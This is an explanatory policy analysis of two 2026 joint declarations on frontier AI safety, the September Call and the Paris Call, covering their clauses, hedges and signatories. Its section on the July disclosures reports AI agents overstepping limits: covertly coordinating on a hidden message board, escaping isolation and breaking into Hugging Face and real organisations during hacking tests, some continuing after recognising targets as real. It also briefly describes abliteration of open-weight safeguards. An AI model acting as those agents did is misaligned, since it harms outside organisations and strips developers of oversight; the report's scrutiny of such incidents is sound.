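# Joint government declarations on frontier AI safeguards: what they say, who signed and whether they bind anyone

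## What a joint AI declaration is and why two appeared in late 2026

A joint declaration is a text in which several governments state together how they see a problem and what they want done about it. Governments have issued them on artificial intelligence since 2023, usually at summits. In the autumn of 2026 they issued two more, seven weeks apart, on the most capable AI models. Both were largely the work of middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have real diplomatic or economic weight. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the September Call) on 21 September. President Emmanuel Macron of France followed on 9 November with the "Paris Call for AI safety and security" (the Paris Call), which AI companies signed alongside governments.

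### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), agreed by governments that met at Bletchley Park in England, applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that meet this definition change as the field advances, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it. The two 2026 declarations use the term without defining it, which leaves open who decides which models it covers.

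In pre-deployment testing, testers try to find out what dangerous things a model can do and how it fails before a company releases it or puts it to use. A common test of hacking ability is the "capture-the-flag" challenge, which Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers hide a secret on a machine in a closed network, give the model a fictional scenario and tell it to break in and fetch the secret. Anthropic began with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added harder tests, in which a model has to find previously unknown software flaws. To measure what the underlying model can do, the company runs these tests without the filters and monitoring that surround its released models, which is safe only as long as the test environment stays sealed.

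Besides hacking, the Paris Call's signatories single out nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks and the loss of human control over an AI system, according to a French presidency communiqué reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

In an independent evaluation, qualified people who do not work for the developer do this kind of assessment. Some work for private firms such as Irregular, which builds and helps run test environments for Anthropic. Others work for governments or for research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Evaluators are not all equally independent, since some, like Irregular, are vendors to the company whose models they test.

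Access varies just as much, and an outsider may get no more than a paying customer does. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, British and American government testers have probed Anthropic and OpenAI models with access that customers do not have. For an outside review of its 2026 incidents, Anthropic discussed giving METR every transcript and letting it sample from the models involved. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and suggested giving evaluators "employee-like access", so that they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices and can report misbehaviour by its models. The September Call asks for "sufficient" access, which could cover most of this range.

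Most of the government testers work at an AI safety institute or AI security institute, a public body that tests advanced models and develops methods for testing them. Britain launched the first in 2023, and ministers told the UK Parliament that it would build the state's own ability to do safety testing and research. Singapore's institute helps develop evaluation tools and shared good practices. National institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Testing a model does not by itself give an institute the power to stop its release.

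### Declarations, treaties, laws and pledges

A declaration is a political commitment. A government that ignores one may lose credibility with its partners, but no court will hear the case. A treaty is an agreement under international law, and a state that consents to one and then breaks it commits a legal wrong against the other parties. National law binds companies directly, whether or not they agreed to it, and regulators and courts enforce it.

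A company pledge is a promise by the firms themselves. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to a UK Government press release, they promised to publish frameworks for measuring their models' risks and to state which risks they would treat as intolerable.

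No joint declaration gives its signatories the power that the US government used on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. The company shut them down worldwide without notice, as Bitter (2026) recounts in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. The September Call creates no UN agency, technical thresholds or compulsory global testing, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, and governments would still have to negotiate all three. The "mandatory" testing in the Call is something its signatories want, and it does not yet bind anyone.

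Advocates of binding rules have criticized voluntary commitments for some time. After the Paris summit of February 2025, a column in the Deccan Herald argued that governments should have turned the voluntary commitments of earlier summits into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results, and should have set a deadline for binding international law.

### Statements from 2023 to June 2026

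The two calls of 2026 come after six earlier statements.

- In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed through its Hiroshima process on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.
- On 1–2 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and to develop national policies in response.
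- On 21 May 2024 ten countries and the European Union backed new and larger AI safety institutes and promised to link them, in the UK Government's text of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024).
- In February 2025 the signatories of a Paris summit statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI undertook, under the heading of trust and safety, to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency, as the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* shows.
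- In February 2026, in New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a declaration that Fortune (2026) described as a nonbinding agreement on principles of inclusive, human-centric AI development.
- On 17 June 2026, at Evian in France, the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI, and their cyber experts to share more information on frontier models, in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

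Over these three years, the number of signatories mostly grew while the declarations covered less about safety. At Bletchley, governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Paris, they noted the earlier voluntary commitments and then turned to access and sustainability. China signed the Paris statement, but Britain and the United States refused. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the British government found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi text, but it was mainly about making sure the benefits of AI reach everyone.

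The leaders' statement from the G7 summit in Evian included only a few lines on frontier models, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with G7 leaders for the first time. Bitter reports that the leaders agreed on data sharing, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards. The French presidency later presented the Paris Call as a continuation of these discussions.

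### The July disclosures

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

The trouble began during training in May. OpenAI had put its agents (models that carry out a task step by step on their own) into isolated virtual computers, many of them without internet access or a way to contact other agents. On 12 May one agent left a note for others on an internal server that models could install software from. Other agents found such notes, and the server became a message board. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet by making the same server send requests on its behalf. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a server outage in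 early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the board, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

By 8 July the agents had a new board. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved until then. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them collected Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and the next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July,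 three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's, so the public does not depend entirely on the company's account.

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July the company reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, in three incidents, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. These models did not have to break out of anything, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them with internet access, although Anthropic's instructions stated that there was none.

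In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the code stole that company's credentials. In the third, an unreleased test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

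Anthropic classes all this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. That seems fair for the open internet connection but is harder to accept for Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, the model's reasoning at some point identified the system as real, yet it never stopped for that reason.

Both companies' cases arose during testing, so a rule that only requires developers to test before deployment would not have prevented them. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so the rule might not have covered that model unless "deployment" includes a company's internal use. A more secure test environment, outside scrutiny of it and quick reporting to the victims would have helped more.

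### The September warnings

In September people inside the industry warned about AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, with no past cases to check it against. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and said building the technology too fast was "reckless". Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, backed him.

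CNA reported that some critics suspected the leading firms of wanting to hold back competitors, or of looking for a reason to cut spending before they sold shares to the public. That suspicion is reasonable about the executives' motives, but it does not explain away the July cases, which the companies documented in detail and which embarrassed them.

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for frontier developers on 14 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation on 18 September, and OpenAI published safety and security proposals on 21 September. The same day, a UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

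### The two declarations and the questions to put to them

The September Call also came out on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Norwegian outlet VG that he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He compared their proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, cites both the recent break-ins and the warnings of "leading scientists and executives". The signatories do not ask for the slowdown those executives had proposed.

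The Paris Call closed a meeting of about 50 heads of government, company chiefs, researchers and others, some in Paris and some by video. According to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, Macron wrote that day that the speed of AI brought real risks to collective security, and he named three priorities: independent and public evaluation, shared alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers. The French presidency described the call as the first declaration to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made safety promises at Seoul, so the call is new mainly because it puts companies and governments in one text. It is separate from the 2018 Paris Call, which concerned cyberspace, and from the Paris summit statement of February 2025.

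A reader who has to judge either declaration can put the same questions to it:

1. What do the signatories ask for, and from whom?
2. Who signed, and which governments and companies that matter most stayed away?
3. Does any part of it create a legal obligation?
4. What does the law already require of the same companies?
5. What has anyone done since because of it?

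## What the two declarations of 2026 ask for, clause by clause

Both declarations are short. The September Call has fewer than 300 words before the signatures, and the Paris Call is more than three times as long. In texts this short, a single verb can determine whether a company has promised to do something or only agreed that the subject is important.

In the September Call, national leaders and a few other senior officials set out what they wanted done, and no company signed. In November, companies signed alongside governments in Paris, and much of that text is in the first person. A company can therefore break its word only on the November declaration, and only if it signed.

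### The three demands of the September Call

The text on the Finnish president's website opens with the benefits of AI, the recent break-ins and the warnings from inside the field. The leaders then state the principles that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that people must develop and use it in line with international law. They address neither principle to anyone in particular. They then welcome "recently launched initiatives", without naming any, and make three demands.

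The leaders first ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks".

The mandatory testing in this clause is part of a protocol that the company itself writes. The protocol can bind the company's staff, who then may not skip the tests to meet a launch date, but it does not bind the company, which can rewrite it at any time. Only someone outside the company with the power to compel it could make testing mandatory in the ordinary sense, and the signatories name no such authority.

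The leaders' second demand is addressed to governments, which can pass laws, but it doesn't ask them to require testing. The only law the leaders mention anywhere is international law. Perhaps they meant that each country should make testing compulsory in its own way, and the wording allows that reading. But a company could cite the same sentence to argue that testing is not compulsory.

The leaders also left the main terms undefined. For "frontier", they could have borrowed the Bletchley wording, which, as SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted it, covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models". That definition is loose and does not settle whether a model a few months behind the leader counts, but it would have given governments and companies a common wording to argue over. Without a definition, a developer can decide for itself that its model is not a frontier model.

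"Qualified" has the same gap, because the leaders mention no body that accredits evaluators and no rule about who picks them. A company could choose and pay its own evaluator and call it qualified. "Sufficient access" is a little clearer, because the words "to assess risks" imply that evaluators must get enough access to do that. That should rule out giving them only what a paying customer gets, because the filters on a released model hide what the underlying model can do. It should probably also rule out giving them only a few days' access just before a launch. But the company holds the model, and the leaders name nobody who could overrule it in a dispute.

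The declarations also don't specify what should happen after a bad result. A company could test a model, let outsiders examine it, learn that it gives real help with building a weapon, and release it anyway, and it would still have done everything in the first demand. Readers who care about outcomes may find this omission more serious than the missing definitions.

The first demand is that companies publish safety frameworks, which some firms already promised at Seoul in 2024, and allow outside evaluation with enough access to be useful. Outside evaluation goes further than publishing a framework, and would make the most difference if companies took it seriously.

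The second demand goes to governments and "regional organisations", of which the European Union is the obvious example, since the president of its Commission signed. They have three tasks:

- to "further develop and coordinate common standards";
- to strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents";
- to make sure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".

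The leaders do not say which standards they mean. They also do not say who should report incidents to whom, how quickly, or what counts as serious. Without a shared definition, the developer decides first, and often alone, whether an incident is serious. Anthropic disclosed its test incidents, but another firm might have decided that a malicious package left online for an hour was not a serious safety incident.

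The task about access for all regions has the firmest verb in the document, "ensure", and reflects the leaders' wish in the opening for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries". Few states have an institute that can test a frontier model, and the rest have to rely on what a developer or a foreign government tells them. Sharing expertise would help them, but the signatories set aside no money for it and name nobody to organise it.

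The third demand is addressed to the members of the United Nations, who should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". The institution should be able to set standards, "enable verification", and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre's comparison with the nuclear agency does not appear in the text.

Because governments would only have to explore the idea, a working group that met twice and advised against the institution would satisfy this demand. The powers on the list are also modest. Enabling verification requires less than carrying it out, and could mean only publishing methods for national inspectors to use. Convening states means only calling a meeting. The leaders do not suggest that the institution could order a company to stop training a model, or that the states at the meeting would have to agree on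 anything.

The capability thresholds are the most interesting idea in the Call and the least developed. Each is a defined level of ability at which a model triggers extra duties or an international response. Suppose states had set one at the ability to find unknown software flaws and use them against a live target. OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face in July, two months before the leaders signed, so the states would already have had to meet. But they would have known this only if OpenAI or Hugging Face had told them. A threshold therefore depends on the evaluators and incident reports in the first two demands, and those depend on definitions that nobody has written yet.

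### Who promises what in the Paris Call

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) the day after the signing. The signatories place it in a line of earlier efforts: the Hiroshima process, the Seoul company commitments, the G7 meeting at Evian, a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, and the September Call. They leave out Bletchley and do not define a frontier model.

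The opening is friendlier to business than the September text. The signatories write that advanced AI should be "widely available to all" and that its adoption drives economic, scientific and social progress. Their first point of agreement is the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which most companies would be happy to endorse because predictable rules can also be light.

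Governments (called "policy makers"), researchers and developers make promises, sometimes together and sometimes separately. How much they promise depends on the verb. A signatory that "commits to" something promises to do it. One that is "committed to establishing" or "working on" something promises to make an effort. One that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something accepts that the subject matters but promises nothing.

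| Who | Verb | What | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | "are committed to establishing" | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | "building on existing frameworks" |
| All together | "agree to publish" | Evaluation findings in a standard format, with a public repository | only "non-sensitive" findings |
| All together | "commit to ensure" | Strict compliance with safety standards, with outside evaluation | standards that national authorities have "established or recognized" |
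| All together | "are committed to" | Information sharing, reporting and early warning | none |
| All together | "recognize the value of" | Better incident reporting, and exploring a cooperation mechanism | "whether" it would help |
| Governments | "recognize the need" | Laws that clarify responsibility for large-scale damage | none |
| Governments | "commit to offer" | Secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers | "systemic risks"; "on reasonable grounds" |
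| Developers | "commit to disclose" | Capabilities, limitations and risks | "known" risks |
| Developers | "commit to" support | Evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate"; "proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Developers | "commit to implement" | Mechanisms to shut models down, including in training and internal use | "within their control" |
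| Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk that people remove a model's safeguards | "while preserving the benefits" of open-weight development |
| Developers | "recognize the importance" | Risk management, real-time monitoring, internal attack tests, protected reporting lines | none |
| Developers | "are committed to working on" | A governance structure with independent oversight | none |

Governments make only one commitment on their own, the whistleblower channels, while developers make three. That is lopsided for a text that governments organised, and it may explain why the French presidency presented the companies' commitments as the news.

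### First commitment: a common framework and a public repository

Governments, researchers and developers undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It "would be supported by" shared technical standards, tools and methods that keep up with the models. They name the dangers to test for, from hacking and weapons of mass destruction to growing autonomy and misalignment. That makes this part more useful to an evaluator than anything in the September Call, which lists no dangers to test for.

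The signatories are vaguer about who will organise this. They "recognize the role" that NAAIMES, the network of national AI institutes, "can play" in making results comparable and available to more countries, but they assign the job to no one and set no date for the framework. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué did not add a timetable. It also reports that after the meeting Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed technical cooperation on assessing risks but said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

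Her position is compatible with the text, since two countries can run the same test on the same model, get the same score, and still disagree about whether to let the company sell it. But it suggests that at least one signatory expects the word "common" to cover only the measuring, and perhaps nothing more.

The repository is the most concrete idea in the first commitment. Developers now largely choose their own tests and how to report the results, so outsiders have trouble telling whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. The signatories agree to publish results in a standard format and collect them in one public place. *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, from the Canadian broadcaster Global News, argued that this could clarify the cryptic warnings that AI companies often give about their own models. That seems right if the results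 are detailed enough to compare.

The condition that the findings be "non-sensitive" is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped a tester towards a biological weapon would itself be dangerous to publish. But nobody in particular decides what is sensitive, and a company may consider a result sensitive because it is embarrassing or would help a competitor. The signatories also don't say whether "our evaluations" covers tests that a developer runs privately on its own models. The repository "could encompass" protocols for red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests, though it could also hold much less.

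Even so, anyone will be able to check in a year or two whether this promise was kept, by looking for a public repository with comparable results from several companies.

### Second commitment: responsibility, evaluation and shutdown

The second commitment begins with the principle that everyone in the AI business is responsible according to their role. In the strongest sentence of either declaration, the signatories then "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised. This applies at every stage of a model's life, while the authorities supervise compliance and "credible, competent and independent" outsiders evaluate the model.

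Here, unlike in September, the signatories name somebody who can compel a company. They also cover a model's whole life, including training and internal testing, when the July incidents happened. If every country that hosts a frontier developer had rigorous standards and a capable authority, this sentence would achieve most of what people want from a declaration.

Under that condition, a company can comply by doing nothing where no authority has set or recognised a standard. The signatories do not promise to write standards where there are none. An authority may also "recognize" a standard that others wrote, including industry. The wording does not specify whose standards count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies and the United States did not sign, so it is unclear whether they have agreed to follow the rules of Canada or France or only those at home.

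The governments' own paragraph is about liability. They recognise that legal frameworks need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They want this both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development", and these aims can conflict. A law could be clear whether it made developers pay for all the harm their models cause or capped what they pay at a small sum, and the governments don't say which approach they favour.

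Next, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Most of the hedges in this sentence of the declaration apply to outside evaluation, but the word "known" also limits what a company has to disclose. A company that does little testing will know of fewer risks, so it can keep this commitment more easily than one that tests thoroughly.

The wording on outside evaluation is defensive. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That puts four conditions, two of them nearly the same, on a promise to "support" evaluators, which need not mean giving them access. Proportionality is a sensible principle, since a small model for making videos doesn't need as much scrutiny as a model with serious hacking skills. The phrase about existing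 practices is harder to defend, because it requires companies that already let government institutes and outside researchers work closely with their models to keep doing so, but allows companies that give no access to continue giving none.

The hedged sentence also fits poorly with the joint one a few lines earlier, in which the same companies accept independent third-party evaluation without the qualifier "where appropriate". Someone who wanted to hold a developer to its word would quote the joint sentence, and the developer would cite the hedged one in reply. The developer would probably have the stronger argument, because the hedged sentence is more specific and deals only with developers.

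Developers make a firmer promise on shutdown, committing to install fail-safe mechanisms that shut down model operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". The clause lists restrictions, pauses and shutdowns in brackets as examples, so a mechanism that only restricts a model may be enough.

Companies can already do this for models that run on their own servers, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two of its models in June. The clause adds a reference to training and internal use. This gives OpenAI's critics in particular a signed undertaking from the company about models it never meant to release, which they did not have before July.

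An off switch would not have been enough in July, though. OpenAI could interrupt its agents, but early that month it resumed its tests without grasping how much the agents were communicating. A company has to notice trouble before it can use an off switch, and that requires monitoring. The Paris Call includes real-time monitoring, but only among the things whose importance the developers "recognize". The developers promise to have an off switch but do not say when they would use it, which leaves that decision to them.

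The words "within their control" exclude open-weight models from the shutdown promise. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, and cannot then switch off the copies or stop people from altering them. One method of alteration, which the signatories mention by name, is abliteration, in which a user finds the part of the model's internal activity that goes with refusing a request and edits the weights to suppress it. Developers acknowledge this risk and the importance of dealing with it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development", but they do not promise to do anything about it. The Paris Call therefore barely covers open-weight models, although they are the hardest to recall. A stricter clause would have been hard to agree, because the signatories include Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models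 for download, and Mistral AI, which publishes many of its own.

The final clauses cover developers' internal arrangements. They recognise the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring, rigorous internal red-teaming and "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers". The governance commitment is to "working on" a structure with defined responsibilities, enough resources and independent oversight, so a company could spend years on it without breaking the commitment.

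### Third commitment: incident reports, early warning and whistleblowers

All three groups are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alerts "essential" to stop one failure from setting off others. Their wording is weaker on the details. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements so that everyone classifies incidents the same way and shares information in time. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, "and what its scope could be".

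They want people to report serious cyber incidents, cases in which people lose control of an AI system, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". This list is well chosen. It reaches further than the "serious safety incidents" in the September declaration because it covers warnings that come before any harm. For example, when one of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet in May, it might not have counted as a serious incident because nobody outside the company had yet been harmed, but it was plainly a precursor signal.

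However, no reporting system could have passed on that signal unless the company had understood it. A common classification might help companies understand such signals if it gives engineers a category for odd events and a reason to report them to management.

The Paris Call covers information sharing between companies and governments, among governments, and among AI companies, but not with the organisations harmed. Hugging Face would have had a claim on OpenAI's information as a fellow AI company. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had no such claim, as far as is known, and might never have noticed on their own. Under the Paris Call, a developer could report such a case promptly to its government and its competitors and never tell the organisation whose data its model had reached. The September Call does not close this gap, since it refers only to "shared" reporting.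 Neither text sets a deadline.

The whistleblower clause is the governments' one clear promise. They commit to provide safe, private channels for employees and others who have "reasonable grounds" to worry about systemic risks, so that nobody need fear being sued or fired for speaking up. The two limits are mild, since employees do not have to be right and "systemic" risks should cover most of what worries people about frontier models, though perhaps not a single break-in. Preventing retaliation is harder than setting up the channels. A government can open a confidential mailbox within weeks, but an employer who works out who wrote to it can still fire that person unless the law forbids it. To keep the whole promise, a government may therefore have to change its employment law, and it may have no way to protect citizens who work for a developer abroad.

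### Different versions and summaries

Several governments published their own copies of the Paris text, and the copies differ. In the French presidency's English version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want quick results "in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch text has the same four items. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification and ends the list with "incident reporting and risk management". Canadian officials last changed that page at 19:28 on the day of the signing. Neither Canada nor France appears to have explained the difference.

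The difference between the copies matters less than it might, because the list describes what the participants agree is urgent and doesn't commit them to anything. In the Dutch text, the word "verification" appears only in this list, so even the longer version contains no undertaking that anyone will check whether signatories keep their promises. Canada's prime minister had also signed the September Call seven weeks earlier, which includes a request for an institution that can "enable verification". Still, anyone who quotes the Paris Call on this point should say which copy they are using. The copies also have different titles and lists of signatories.

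The summaries drift further from the text than the copies do. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), a report based on the French presidency's communiqué, makes several promises sound firmer:

- Developers will inform the public about their models' abilities and risks. In the text they "disclose" them, and it does not say to whom.
- Developers will make evaluation by independent experts easier. The four conditions are gone.
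- Governments have committed themselves to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm. In the text they recognise a need.
- The signatories have committed themselves to strengthening incident reporting. In the text they recognise the value of doing so.

In the report, governments only "plan" to open channels for whistleblowers, but the text commits them to offering these channels. Some of this may be the newspaper's paraphrase rather than the presidency's wording. Translation also plays a part. Macron wrote that he had secured commitments to "responsabiliser" those who develop models, which NDTV translated as "holding those who develop models accountable". The French verb can have the gentler sense of getting people to take responsibility, which is closer to what the developers signed.

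### The two declarations side by side

| Subject | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies to write protocols with "mandatory" testing before deployment; no authority named to compel it | A common evaluation framework, and compliance with national standards throughout a model's life; no specific demand for tests before release |
| Evaluator access | "Sufficient access" for "qualified evaluators" | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices |
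| Incident reports | Governments to strengthen "shared reporting" of serious incidents | Signatories see value in common classes and timely sharing, including early signals of harm |
| Shutdown | Nothing | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms for models within their control, including in training |
| Liability | Nothing | Governments recognise that laws need to clarify responsibility |
| Open-weight models | Nothing | Developers acknowledge the risk that people remove safeguards |
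| International institution | UN members to "explore" one that can set standards, enable verification and convene states | Signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The Paris Call covers more ground than the September Call. It includes a promise on shutdown, which the September Call does not address, and it is more exact about the risks evaluators should test for and the kinds of incident companies and governments should share. But it is weaker on three of the seven subjects. It drops the word "mandatory" from testing. It offers evaluators support where appropriate, instead of saying they should have sufficient access. The September Call also wanted UN members to explore an institution, whereas the Paris Call refers only to a mechanism that might help with incident reports and does not mention thresholds.

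The September and November documents are not drafts of the same text, so the hedges in the second don't show that the companies watered it down, though they may have. Governments could ask for whatever they liked in September because the firms did not have to agree, whereas each firm had to sign the November text. A hedged promise from OpenAI may well be worth more than an unhedged demand made of it, because critics can quote the promise back to the company. But the hedges make a breach hard to prove. If a developer turns an evaluator away next year and says that the request was not appropriate, the Paris Call gives the evaluator no way to show otherwise.

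### CeSIA's objection and the organisers' case

The day after the signing, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc noted that the companies had promised shutdown switches and outside testing but that there were no shared risk limits.

Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had argued in a newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), for an international body that could set common red lines and check that everyone respects them. It wrote that the alternative is to rely on voluntary principles, which people are bound to abandon, get round or ignore. CeSIA also cited a declaration in which 145 university professors in Germany had just demanded binding safety rules.

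A red line bans something outright, so it is stricter than a capability threshold, which requires a response, such as more tests or a meeting of states, when a model crosses it. CeSIA helped to lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines (*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*), launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and over 90 organisations backed it. Its examples of dangers that AI could make worse include engineered pandemics, large-scale disinformation and threats to international security.

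CeSIA is factually correct that the Paris Call contains no red line or threshold. It specifies no level of risk at which a company must stop, so each developer still decides that for itself. Two developers with the same test results in the shared repository could draw opposite conclusions without breaking any promise.

Governments had already recognised, in a 2024 ministerial statement at Seoul, that they had a role in identifying appropriate risk thresholds. *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, a paper the think tank CFG wrote before the Paris summit of February 2025, urged them to take the first joint steps towards standard international thresholds. It quoted the French special envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, who wanted that summit to "move to concrete actions". Nearly two years later the September signatories mentioned thresholds without setting any, and the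 Paris signatories did not mention them.

The organisers do not seem to have answered CeSIA directly. They argue that the company commitments are new and cite Macron's three priorities, on which he said everyone at the meeting had made promises. The text remains open to new signatories. ABC Color reported that the presidency's communiqué also recorded agreement on the need for an international governance framework, but the text itself refers only to a regulatory framework, without the word "international".

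The case can be made more strongly than the presidency made it. A shared limit needs a shared measurement. If one company reports that its model gives "moderate" help with a biological weapon and another reports a score of 40 per cent on its own test, nobody can tell which of them has crossed a line, or decide where the line should be. Common tests and a public repository would provide that shared measurement. On this view, Paris was a necessary first step. If Macron had demanded red lines in November 2026, some of the companies would not have signed, and nobody could have applied the resulting rule.

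That argument has merit, but the Paris signatories did not describe their framework as a step towards limits. They set no date for choosing limits and gave nobody the task, so the measuring could go on indefinitely without leading to any. Some red lines also need very little measurement. States could agree now that no developer may knowingly let a model attack outside systems in a test, and after July the reason for such a rule was clear without a benchmark.

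The Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, of the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against anything in the text and that "this is what we need". But he said it lacked regulators to follow it up, and without them he expected it to fail as earlier voluntary standards had. CeSIA would disagree with him that the content is sufficient. His complaint would still apply if CeSIA got its red lines, though, because somebody would have to notice when a company crossed one.

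## Who signed, who stayed out and how to count them

Reports give different totals for both declarations. The organisers left both texts open to new signatories, so some lists are out of date. Some reporters and officials have also counted people, while others have counted countries or everyone who joined a video call. Even a correct total is of limited use, because a government with a leading developer on its territory counts the same as one that has never tested a model.

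### The 22 names on the September Call

The President of the Republic of Finland published the September Call with 22 names under it, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Nordic and Baltic countries: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway
- the rest of Europe, with Türkiye: Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and Türkiye
- the Gulf and Asia: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates
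- Africa: Kenya and South Africa
- elsewhere: Australia and Canada

Finland has two names on the list, President Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo, probably because they share responsibility for Finnish foreign policy. Seventeen countries signed through a president or head of government. Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE signed through their foreign ministers, so "world leaders" doesn't quite fit every signatory. No Latin American country signed at the launch, and only two G7 countries did, Canada and Germany.

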